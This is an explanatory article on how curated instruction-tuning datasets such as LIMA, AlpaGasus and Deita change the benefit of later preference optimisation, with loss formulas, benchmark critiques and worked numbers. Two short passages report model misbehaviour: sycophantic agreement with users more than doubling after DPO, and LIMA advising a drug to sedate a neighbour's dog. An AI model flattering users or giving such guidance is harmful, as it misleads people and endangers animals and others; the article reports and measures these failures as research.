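# How curated instruction-tuning data changes the benefit of later preference optimisation

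## What do the two training stages do, and how is the benefit of the second measured?

Post-training turns a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions. It usually has at least two stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts with example answers. Preference optimisation then trains it on comparisons between answers, so that the preferred kind becomes more likely. Since 2023, small curated datasets such as LIMA (1,000 examples) and AlpaGasus (9,000) have provided much of the benefit once credited to far larger SFT datasets, which makes it less clear what preference optimisation adds. Good examples might leave it less to improve, give it a better starting point, or both.

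### Training on example answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During pretraining, developers run it over an enormous quantity of text and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting base model encodes a great deal of knowledge but is a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, shows how Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a list of dates and other fragments typical of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which adds post-training to that base model, outputs Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

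SFT keeps the loss of pretraining and changes the data. (A loss is a number that training drives down.) For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$ it is the negative log-probability of the answer:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its current parameters $\theta$, and the sum runs over the tokens of the answer, each predicted from the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole answer then has probability 0.36, and the loss is 1.02. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over the dataset. The sum excludes the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to write answers and not to predict questions.

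This formula has no term for an example's quality or for answers the model should avoid. Every example counts as correct, so a careless answer changes the parameters in the same way as a careful one, which is the basic reason to curate. Dataset sizes have varied widely. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for later assistants, needed roughly 10,000 examples, while Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models.

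### Training on comparisons

Preference optimisation normally starts from the SFT model. It uses preference pairs, each made up of one prompt and two answers. A person or a model labels one answer as chosen and the other as rejected.

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a reward model. Developers collect preference pairs and train a second network, the reward model, to give chosen answers a higher number than rejected ones. The language model then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty grows as the model drifts away from the SFT model, because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it has seen. The usual link between rewards and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one answer beats another is

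$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two rewards and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Put another way, the log-odds of a win equal the difference in reward.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same objective needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, trains on the pairs directly:

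$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_c}{q_c} - \beta \log\frac{p_r}{q_r}\right)$$

The model in training, $\pi_\theta$, assigns probability $p_c$ to the chosen answer and $p_r$ to the rejected answer. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the SFT model, assigns them probabilities $q_c$ and $q_r$. The fraction $p_c/q_c$ compares the chosen answer's current probability with its probability before DPO began, and $p_r/q_r$ does the same for the rejected answer. The logarithms of these fractions, multiplied by the strength parameter $\beta$, serve as the two rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss falls as $p_c/q_c$ rises relative to $p_r/q_r$.

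Before the first update the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69, for every pair and every SFT model. A curated SFT model that already favours the chosen answers starts at the same loss as one that does not, because the loss depends only on movement away from the reference. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the expression in brackets becomes 0.5, $\sigma$ of it is 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. Each pair's weight in the update starts at one half and shrinks as the model separates the two answers. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, it can also fall while both answers become less likely, and Lambert reports that this happens in practice.

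A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference, because the two log-ratios need to differ by less to give the chosen answer the same chance of winning. For a 90% chance, the bracket must reach 2.2, so the log-ratios must differ by 22 when $\beta$ is 0.1 but by only 4.4 when it is 0.5.

The SFT model is therefore both the starting point and the anchor for the second stage. Skipping SFT makes the base model the anchor. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) found in *Balancing the Budget* that this works badly for mathematics, where the step-by-step answers they wanted differed greatly from what the base model tended to write.

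Current pipelines often have more than these two stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check. Several of the 2026 recipes in Lambert's book go on to train specialist models and merge their skills into one model. An experiment on SFT and DPO alone tests only part of such a pipeline, and a later stage can still change the resulting ranking.

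### What the chat benchmarks measure

The experiments on curated data repeatedly use three benchmarks. A language model judges the responses in MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, and a program judges them in IFEval.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote the 80 questions of MT-Bench, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence begins with the letter A. GPT-4 marks each reply out of 10, and the score is the average of the 160 marks. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons, and the experts agreed with one another in 81%. When GPT-4 compared two similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time.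 The MT-Bench score avoids this problem because GPT-4 marks each answer separately.

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. The model under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, so the baseline scores 50% against itself. Longer answers tend to score higher. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. The length-controlled version fits a logistic regression that predicts each verdict from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then sets the length term to zero and recomputes the win rate. With this correction, the same two requests gave 41.9%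 and 51.6%, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

IFEval measures instruction-following without relying on judgement. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 541 prompts containing 25 kinds of instruction that a program can verify, such as writing more than 400 words, using no commas, or putting the whole answer in capitals. Prompt-level accuracy counts a prompt only if the model obeys every instruction in it, while instruction-level accuracy counts each instruction separately. Under strict checking, GPT-4 scored 77% at the prompt level and 84% at the instruction level. Loose checking allows for extras such as a polite opening line. IFEval does not penalise an answer for being dull or false.

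These tests can disagree about the same data. Zheng and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 selected conversations and another on a collection with some 77 times as many tokens. The models scored about the same on MT-Bench (5.95 and 6.00), but on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the first scored 37.3 and the second 47.1. Similarly, *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that selected subsets improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset still did better on IFEval. Preference optimisation can also make some behaviour worse. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users more than doubled after DPO. The measured benefit therefore depends on the test, and averaging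 several tests into one number can hide the effect being studied.

### Gain, final score and interaction

The final score is the model's score after both stages, and the gain is the final score minus the score before the second stage. To measure how curation changes the gain, an experimenter trains two SFT models, one on curated data and one on uncurated data, and tests each before and after the same preference training, which gives four scores. The numbers below are invented and could be percentages on IFEval.

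| SFT data | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Curated | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Curated minus uncurated | 10 | 5 | −5 |

The bottom right-hand cell is the interaction, which is the gain after curated SFT minus the gain after uncurated SFT. Subtracting down the last column (20 − 25) or along the last row (5 − 10) gives the same value, −5. So the curated model's final lead is always its lead after SFT plus the interaction, here 10 + (−5) = 5.

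Changing the curated model's final score, and nothing else, separates the possible outcomes. At 85 the gains add up. DPO is worth 25 points from either start, the interaction is zero and the lead of 10 survives intact. At 80, as in the table, the gain shrinks but the final score is still higher. At 72 the gain has shrunk to 12, the interaction is −13, and the model with the better examples finishes 3 points behind. (Above 85 the interaction would be positive, meaning that curation made DPO more effective.)

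"Less room for improvement" and "a better start" can both be true, though much of the argument over curated data treats them as rivals. The first is about the gain and the second, in its ordinary sense, is about the final score. In the table, both are true at 80. Lambert makes both points without numbers, saying that RLHF needs a strong starting point and that a model that goes through further stages can recover from some noise in its SFT data. *Olmo 3* reports measurements from one stage later, where RLVR gave better results overall after DPO than directly after SFT. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the DPO model was hard to improve further, while the SFT model's score rose until it was close to the DPO model's.

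Readers need final scores to choose an SFT set, and gains to see whether DPO did less. Both measures also depend on what "the same preference training" means. Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling both answers in each pair from the SFT model, so two SFT models would produce different sets of pairs. Reusing one public set keeps the pairs identical, but they may resemble one model's output more than the other's. Both choices are defensible, but they answer slightly different questions.

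### Scores near the ends of the scale

Measuring gains in percentage points makes a negative interaction look larger than it is when scores are high, because no score can exceed 100%. The odds of success are $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the score as a fraction. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises a score of 50% to 60%, a gain of 10 points, but raises a score of 90% to only 93.1%, a gain of 3.1 points. The better SFT model starts closer to 100%, so its gain in points tends to be smaller even when DPO multiplies its odds by the same factor.

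The usual correction is to compare scores as log-odds, $\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$, so that multiplying the odds by the same factor always counts as the same gain. In the invented table, the uncurated model goes from 0 to 1.10, a gain of 1.10, and the curated model goes from 0.41 to 1.39, a gain of 0.98. The interaction is still negative, at −0.12. To match the uncurated model's gain in log-odds, the curated model would have had to reach 81.8%, compared with 85% to match its gain in percentage points. The choice of scale therefore accounts for 3.2 points of the 5-point shortfall, and only the other 1.8 can be attributed to a smaller benefit from DPO.

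When win rates are near zero, raw percentage points would distort the comparison in the opposite direction and make DPO look far more effective on the better starting model. Small models often have single-digit win rates on AlpacaEval. A rise from 2% to 4% is the same change in log-odds as a rise from 10% to 18.5%, but the second is more than four times as large in percentage points.

Log-odds suit win rates best because, in the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a win are the difference in quality between two models. Dubois and colleagues build their length correction on the same scale. For IFEval, log-odds are only a sensible convention. They do not apply to MT-Bench, whose marks out of 10 are not probabilities, although MT-Bench also has a ceiling, and GPT-4 already averaged 8.99 in 2023.

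Noise is the other difficulty, and it is worse for an interaction than for a single score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where a model that solves half has a standard error of 4 points because there are so few problems. The same formula gives about 2 points for one score on IFEval's 541 prompts. An interaction combines four scores, and their errors accumulate. If the four were independent, the −5 in the table would have a standard error of 3.9, and the true value could easily be zero. Experimenters can reduce this error because all the models answer the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends taking differences question by question, which removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others, and sampling several answers to each. Neither step accounts for the variation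 between training runs, which experimenters can measure only by repeating the training with different random seeds.

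## How much can a small curated set achieve on its own?

On open-ended chat, a model trained on a few thousand well-chosen examples can match one trained on ten to a hundred times as many. The evidence is weaker for other tasks. Larger sets have sometimes done better on coding and factual knowledge, and random subsets can do as well as curated ones of the same size. Most of the early evidence comes from three 2023 projects, LIMA, AlpaGasus and Deita, which chose their examples in quite different ways.

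### LIMA: 1,000 examples, mostly from forums

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model LLaMA on exactly 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. They wanted the prompts to vary but the answers to share one style, that of a helpful assistant. They were motivated by the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining and learns a format from alignment.

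| Source | Examples | Average answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Stories from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
| Prompts and answers by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

The wikiHow articles are a fifth of the examples but about half of the answer text. The researchers took highly rated questions from Stack Exchange and kept the top answer if its score was at least 10. A program then dropped answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers. The researchers picked the Reddit stories by hand. They kept an even tone in the 200 answers they wrote themselves and often acknowledged the question before answering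 it. Thirteen of their prompts were toxic or malicious, and they wrote partial or full refusals to these.

Training ran for 15 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 32, or about 31 updates per epoch. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds a text, rose on held-out Stack Exchange answers during training. This normally indicates overfitting, but the model's own answers kept improving. Zhou and colleagues had no automatic measure they could trust, so they used 50 further prompts to choose the final checkpoint by hand from between the 5th and 10th epochs. The final model had therefore received only about 160 to 310 updates.

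In the main test, crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of five other models. For each pair, they marked one answer as significantly better or said that neither was.

| Rival | LIMA better | Neither | Rival better | LIMA's estimated share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 64% |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45% |
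| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% | 29% |

### Does the 43% figure mislead?

LIMA's best-known result is that its answers were equal or preferred to GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The essay *MetaAI*, posted on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, objects that LIMA won only 18% of cases and that the other 25% were undecided. GPT-4 won about three times as often as it lost. The last column of the table gives the essay's estimate of the results if every worker had been made to choose. The estimate assumes that strength of preference is normally distributed and that the undecided cases are those with preferences near zero. Splitting the ties evenly gives LIMA a similar win rate against GPT-4, 30.5%.

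The objection to the wording is fair, because readers will take 43% to mean near parity when the fuller numbers show a clear loss. Commenters on the essay replied that competing with GPT-4 at all was impressive, since it was the best model available, and that human judgement is often better evidence than benchmarks, which can leak into training data.

Zhou and colleagues trained Alpaca 65B from the same base model as LIMA, but on 52,000 examples, so comparing the two gives stronger evidence for what a small curated set can achieve. LIMA won twice as often as it lost. The other models in the comparison differ from LIMA in pretraining as well as fine-tuning, so neither its loss to GPT-4 nor its win over text-davinci-003, which had been through RLHF, shows how much preference training adds.

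Another criticism in the essay is that LIMA's makers ran no standard benchmarks. Liu, Zeng and colleagues later ran some in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023). A LLaMA model trained on LIMA's examples averaged 59.8 on four multiple-choice tests, against 60.0 for Vicuna, which had the same kind of base and was trained on 125,000 conversations. On MMLU, one of the four, Vicuna scored 52.9 and the LIMA-trained model 49.6.

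The test may have suited LIMA better than models trained elsewhere, and reanalysing the results cannot correct for this. Members of the research team wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge significant contact between the people who wrote the training prompts and those who wrote the test prompts.

### What a handful of examples can add

To find out why so little data was enough, Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets of 2,000 examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the answers' helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtered Stack Exchange data scored half a point higher than unfiltered data. It also scored higher than wikiHow, where the answers are good but every prompt is a "how to" question. Making the filtered set up to 16 times larger did not improve the ratings.

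The experiment doesn't fully support the usual summary that quality and diversity matter and quantity does not. The quality filter also controls length and bans the first person, so any of these could explain the half-point difference. The wikiHow answers differ from the others in length as well as variety. The marking scheme's top grade also explicitly rewards headings, bullet points and numbered lists. The experiment shows a plateau only in scores from this scheme, for questions from one website.

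Adding examples of a missing skill had a much larger effect. Each of the 1,000 original examples was a single question and answer, and LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns in live conversation. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and retrained from the base model, failures fell to 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. The test covered only ten conversations, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance. In a similar trial, adding six examples with elaborate formatting improved answers to prompts that specified a structure, including one for a marketing plan, a type of document absent from the training set.

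Refusals were less reliable. With 13 examples to learn from, LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts (80%), and to 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worse when the intent was implicit. When asked what to slip into a neighbour's dog's food to make it sleep, it recommended a drug and gave guidance on using it. *MetaAI* points out that nobody ran these 30 prompts on the rival models, so the 80% can't be compared with their results. The criticism is valid, but four unsafe replies to ten malicious requests is still a poor result for an assistant meant for the public.

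### AlpaGasus: filtering by a model's score

Writing and choosing examples by hand is slow. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to select examples from Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions with answers by text-davinci-003, many of which were wrong or irrelevant. ChatGPT rated each answer's accuracy from 0 to 5 and explained its rating. Chen and colleagues kept the 9,229 examples (18%) that scored at least 4.5.

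AlpaGasus fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the full set and on the filtered one, using the same script and number of epochs. GPT-4 compared the models' answers on four sets of prompts, 730 in all, seeing each pair in both orders. At both sizes, the model trained on the filtered set won on all four. Training on the filtered set took less than a fifth as many updates, and for the smaller model it took 14 minutes instead of 80. Three people also judged 160 pairs of answers from the 13-billion-parameter models. By majority vote, the model trained on the filtered set won 63, tied 64 and lost 33.

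AlpaGasus also beat a model trained on 9,000 random examples from Alpaca, which is a more informative control because it separates the effect of better data from the effect of less data. Lowering the score threshold to 4.0 let in 39,000 examples and erased most of the benefit. The resulting model beat full Alpaca on two prompt sets and had no advantage on the other two. Adding more high-scoring examples still helped, as models improved from 3,000 to 6,000 to 9,000 examples and needed about 6,000 to match full Alpaca. The plateau seen in LIMA therefore does not hold for every dataset, even at this small size.

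Filtering had drawbacks that the chat comparisons did not show. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.9 after training on the random 9,000 examples, 38.8 after the filtered 9,000 and 40.9 after the full set, and the larger model's scores followed the same order. On three other benchmarks, the filtered and full sets were less than a point apart. Coding performance suffered because filtering by ChatGPT's ratings removed 88% of the coding examples, compared with 82% of the whole set, and left only 85 coding examples. This loss was unintended. A filter that scores examples one at a time can't account for how many remain in each subject.

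### Deita: complexity, quality and diversity

Liu and colleagues designed their method, Deita, to avoid that problem by combining two scores with a check for near-duplicates. It works as follows.

1. Gather a large pool. Theirs had about 300,000 examples from ShareGPT, UltraChat and WizardLM, collections of answers written largely by ChatGPT.
2. Take 2,000 seed examples from Alpaca. ChatGPT rewrites each instruction five times in succession, making it harder each time by adding constraints, for instance, or steps of reasoning.
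3. Show ChatGPT all six versions in one prompt and have it rank and score them. Train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the results, so that it can predict a complexity score $c$ for any instruction.
4. Do the same with the answers. ChatGPT improves each one five times, then ranks and scores the versions, and a second LLaMA learns to predict a quality score $q$.
5. Give every example in the pool the score $s = c \times q$ and sort from highest to lowest.
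6. Go down the list. Represent each example as a vector taken from LLaMA 13B, and find the most similar example already kept. If their cosine similarity is below 0.9, keep the new example. Otherwise skip it.
7. Stop at the chosen size, usually 6,000.

Suppose one example has a complexity of 5 and a quality of 4, and another has 3 and 6. They score 20 and 18, so the first goes in ahead of the second, and the second goes in only if it is not too similar to anything already there. (The paper calls the quantity in step 6 a distance, and its printed rule keeps examples whose distance is *below* 0.9. Taken literally, that would admit near-duplicates, so similarity must be what is meant.)

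The main novelty is ranking the versions side by side in steps 3 and 4. When ChatGPT rated instructions separately, it gave nearly all of them the same mark. A request for a birthday wish and three progressively more demanding versions of it got 8, 8, 7 and 8 out of 10. When ranked together, they got 1, 2, 4 and 6.

Liu and colleagues compared the method with its predecessors by training LLaMA-1-13B on each selection.

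| Training set | Examples | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,000 | 4.29 | 42.0% |
| AlpaGasus-style selection | 6,000 | 5.61 | 71.2% |
| Random | 6,000 | 5.84 | 73.9% |
| Deita | 6,000 | 6.46 | 77.1% |

(This is an older AlpacaEval, on which GPT-4 scored 95%, so its win rates do not compare with current ones.)

The table does not rank the three projects fairly, because the AlpaGasus-style selection drew on a smaller pool than Deita. Rating all 300,000 examples with ChatGPT was too expensive, so that selection came from a random 50,000, while Deita could search the whole pool. When Deita was restricted to 50,000 examples, the score for its complexity scorer used alone fell from 6.27 to 5.73, below random selection, and the score for its quality scorer fell from 6.19 to 5.85. The smaller pool could therefore account for a large part of the 0.85-point gap between the two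 methods.

LIMA's row is even harder to interpret. Its training set has a sixth as many examples, people wrote most of the answers, and half of MT-Bench consists of follow-up questions, while none of the original 1,000 examples includes one.

The comparison with random selection is the sound one because both sets have 6,000 examples from the same pool. Deita's lead of 0.62 points grew on a newer base model, Mistral-7B, which scored 7.22 when trained on 6,000 Deita examples and 5.89 when trained on 10,000 random ones. However, on 100 prompts, human judges preferred Deita 34 times and random selection 23 times, a difference that chance could easily produce.

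Selection mattered more when the pool was poor. From a weaker pool of 100,000 examples, random selection scored 4.93 and the quality scorer alone scored 5.67, although choosing the longest answers did nearly as well, at 5.65. In the stronger pool, training on 3,000 Deita examples matched training on all 300,000. Adding more examples raised the score at first and then lowered it, because each new example ranked below those already selected. Liu and colleagues also trained their best model with DPO, but these figures are for SFT alone.

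### What does "curated" change?

Each of these comparisons changes a different set of things.

| | LIMA and Alpaca | AlpaGasus and Alpaca | AlpaGasus and random 9,000 | Deita and random 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | differs | differs | same | same |
| Who wrote the answers | differs | same | same | mix may differ |
| Answer quality | differs | differs | differs | differs |
| Variety of prompts | differs | differs by accident | differs by accident | differs by design |

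LIMA's examples have better answers than Alpaca's and a wider range of prompts, but there are fewer of them, and people rather than text-davinci-003 wrote the answers. An experiment that ran DPO on two models, one fine-tuned on each set, would therefore vary all four at once. If DPO helped one model less, any of these differences might be the cause.

Using a different model to write the answers can affect results even if the dataset stays the same size. Chen and colleagues note that a model trained on Alpaca's instructions with answers from GPT-4 reasoned better than the original Alpaca. The *Olmo 3* team similarly replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. But a stronger model doesn't always produce better training data. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project on training data for reasoning, found that training on answers from QwQ-32B worked better than training on answers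 from DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 scores higher on the target benchmarks.

Small sets also generally need more passes during training than large ones. LIMA's recipe allows 15 passes through the data and Deita's allows 6. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested the effect of repetition by training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on worked solutions to mathematics problems. It held the total number of training examples at 6,400, counting repeats, and varied how many were distinct. The model averaged 10.6% on three difficult tests after one pass through 6,400 solutions, and 26.1% after 16 passes through 400. The 400 solutions were not specially selected, so repetition may explain part of the apparent benefit of small curated sets.

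### Selection in 2025 and 2026

The scores from 2023 are outdated because they come from long-superseded base models and pools of at most a few hundred thousand examples. Later work has tested the same ideas on newer models and larger pools, and many of the selection rules did badly.

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, used several methods to select 326,000 examples each from a pool of 5.8 million, drawn from the sources of the open training set Tülu 2. They trained Llama 2 7B on each selection and averaged its scores on seven tests. A random sample balanced across sources averaged 47.5, and the mixture that Tülu 2's makers had put together by hand averaged 49.5. IFD, a popular method that favours examples whose answers remain hard to predict even after the model has seen the question, averaged only 35.7. It beat random selection on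 the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, 57.4 to 43.2, but scored 17.0 on the reading test SQuAD, against 87.9 for random selection, so testing on AlpacaEval alone would have made IFD look successful.

The best method, RDS+, starts from tens or hundreds of sample questions for the skills the developer wants. It uses the model about to be trained to represent the sample questions and the pool as vectors, then takes the closest matches for each question in turn. With about 6% of the pool, RDS+ scored 50.9, within a tenth of a point of training on all of it. It has an advantage over general quality filters because the sample questions resemble the tests. Replacing them with questions from an unrelated chat benchmark lowered the score by only half a point in this trial. In a second trial, with Llama 3.1 8B and the sources of the newer Tülu 3, the same change lowered the score by almost nine points, leaving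 it well below that of random selection.

Why random selection does so well is the subject of Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*. They tried five ways of choosing the hardest examples on three question-answering datasets, and random selection was often as good or better. Their explanation is coverage. They group the full dataset into clusters of similar examples and compare the share $P(j)$ of the full data in each cluster $j$ with the share $Q(j)$ of the subset, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

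$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j P(j)\log\frac{P(j)}{M(j)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j Q(j)\log\frac{Q(j)}{M(j)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

The divergence is zero when the subset has the same proportions as the whole. It is 0.22 (with natural logarithms) when the data fall into two equal clusters and the subset draws on only one. Across methods and subset sizes, higher divergence was associated with lower accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Random samples had the lowest divergence every time, while the hardest examples tended to come from a few regions of the data. This is a correlation, as Pandia and colleagues acknowledge, but it is consistent with the coding results in AlpaGasus.

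Their own method groups the data into as many clusters as it needs examples and takes one example from each. When trained on 2,500 examples chosen this way from a set of 50,000 from Tülu 3, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 62.6 on MMLU and 48.8 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems. Training on all 50,000 gave 62.2 and 48.5. MMLU is a weak test of selection, though, since every method at every size scored between 59.6 and 62.7. The small set fell well short on the programming problems of HumanEval, scoring 31.8 against 45.9 for the full set, and even a quarter of the data reached only 40.2.

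No selection rule has been best across all tasks and models. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* compared 10% subsets and found that IFD did better than Deita on AlpacaEval but worse on BBH. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the best single method depended on the task and model size. In that paper, random subsets came within a point of the full data, on average, for all three base models. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models and likewise found that some combinations of data and task worked across base models, while others depended heavily on the base model.

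Some newer methods therefore fit the selection to the model. *Data-DPO* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes one temporary update to the target model, measures how much the loss on each example falls, and trains a scorer to rank examples with larger falls higher. It uses DPO's formula only to rank data, and the model itself undergoes no preference optimisation. When this score was combined with scores for quality and diversity, subsets of 5% to 15% slightly outperformed the full data, though only in tests on models that take images as well as text.

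### Reasoning, and curated sets that are not small

In 2025 the claim that less is more spread from chat to mathematics. *LIMO* (2025) argues that a few well-made solutions can draw out reasoning ability the model already gained in pretraining. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), *LIMO* collected solutions to 2,125 problems from three reasoning models, kept the best solution to each, ranked these and trained on the top 800. The starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had already been through post-training, so the 800 examples were only part of the post-training behind the result.

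*s1* (2025) has better controls. It selected 1,000 problems for quality, difficulty and diversity from a pool of 59,000 with worked solutions. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, a model trained on a random 1,000 scored 36.7%, and one trained on the full pool scored 53.3%. The 95% interval for the difference between the full pool and the curated 1,000 ran from 13.3 points in favour of the curated set to 20 points in favour of the pool. Because the test had only 30 problems, the curated set may have been as good as the pool or much worse. Training on the curated set took 7 hours of GPU time, compared with 394 for the full pool.

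Later assessments differ. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough, and that adding more sometimes hurts. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) found little difference between sets chosen to resemble the test problems and sets chosen to differ from them, but scores kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. Each doubling therefore brings a similar improvement, so a small set gets much of the benefit, and a developer with a large budget still has reason to add more data.

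Developers of full assistants have mostly continued to use large SFT sets. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, used 2.1 million SFT examples and then 150,000 preference pairs. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model for mathematics and search, concludes that the quality of SFT data matters more than its volume, though its own SFT set still has 4.9 million examples after filtering by rules and a model-based grader.

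Curation in these projects means checking, balancing and replacing data at scale. The model described in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) was first trained on about 2.9 million examples. Its developers then had it answer a separate set of questions and used a second model to diagnose each mistake and describe the data that might correct it. They selected another 512,000 examples to fit those descriptions. This most carefully chosen portion is more than 500 times the size of LIMA.

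## Is alignment mostly a matter of style, and what would that imply for preference training?

Zhou and colleagues built LIMA to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a "model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue any of the rants, sales copy and patient explanations found on the web. On this view, alignment only makes it consistently produce the patient explanations. Alignment here includes both SFT and RLHF, so the hypothesis also covers preference training, although the team did not apply any to LIMA.

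LIMA argues that if alignment is largely about style, a developer could "sufficiently tune a pretrained language model with a rather small set of examples".

The hypothesis therefore makes one claim about where abilities come from and another, its corollary, about how few examples suffice. The corollary doesn't follow from the first claim alone, because a base model might have learned everything it needs to solve equations and still require thousands of worked solutions before it solves them reliably. The corollary also needs the premise that alignment selects something simple, such as a tone or a layout, and it leaves "sufficiently" undefined. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a follow-up to the essay that attacked LIMA's 43% figure, argues that the hypothesis is false if the corollary is. That is true of the two claims and the premise taken together, but someone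 who gives up the premise about style can keep the claim about pretraining.

### Two predictions about the gain

Suppose SFT and preference training only steer a model towards one assistant style. In an invented example, the base model scores 20 on some test, and the ideal style would raise that to 80. Curated SFT reaches 75 and uncurated SFT reaches 60. Preference comparisons that favour the same style can then add at most 5 points to the first model and 20 to the second. Both finish at 80, and the interaction is −15 because curated SFT has already supplied 15 of the 20 points that preference training adds after uncurated SFT.

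The rival prediction assumes that a few examples cannot specify some behaviour, such as when to refuse a request or how to tell which of two fluent answers is correct. Curated SFT could get the tone right without improving this behaviour. If preference comparisons teach it, DPO might add the same amount, for example 15 points, whether or not the SFT data was curated, and the curated model would keep its lead.

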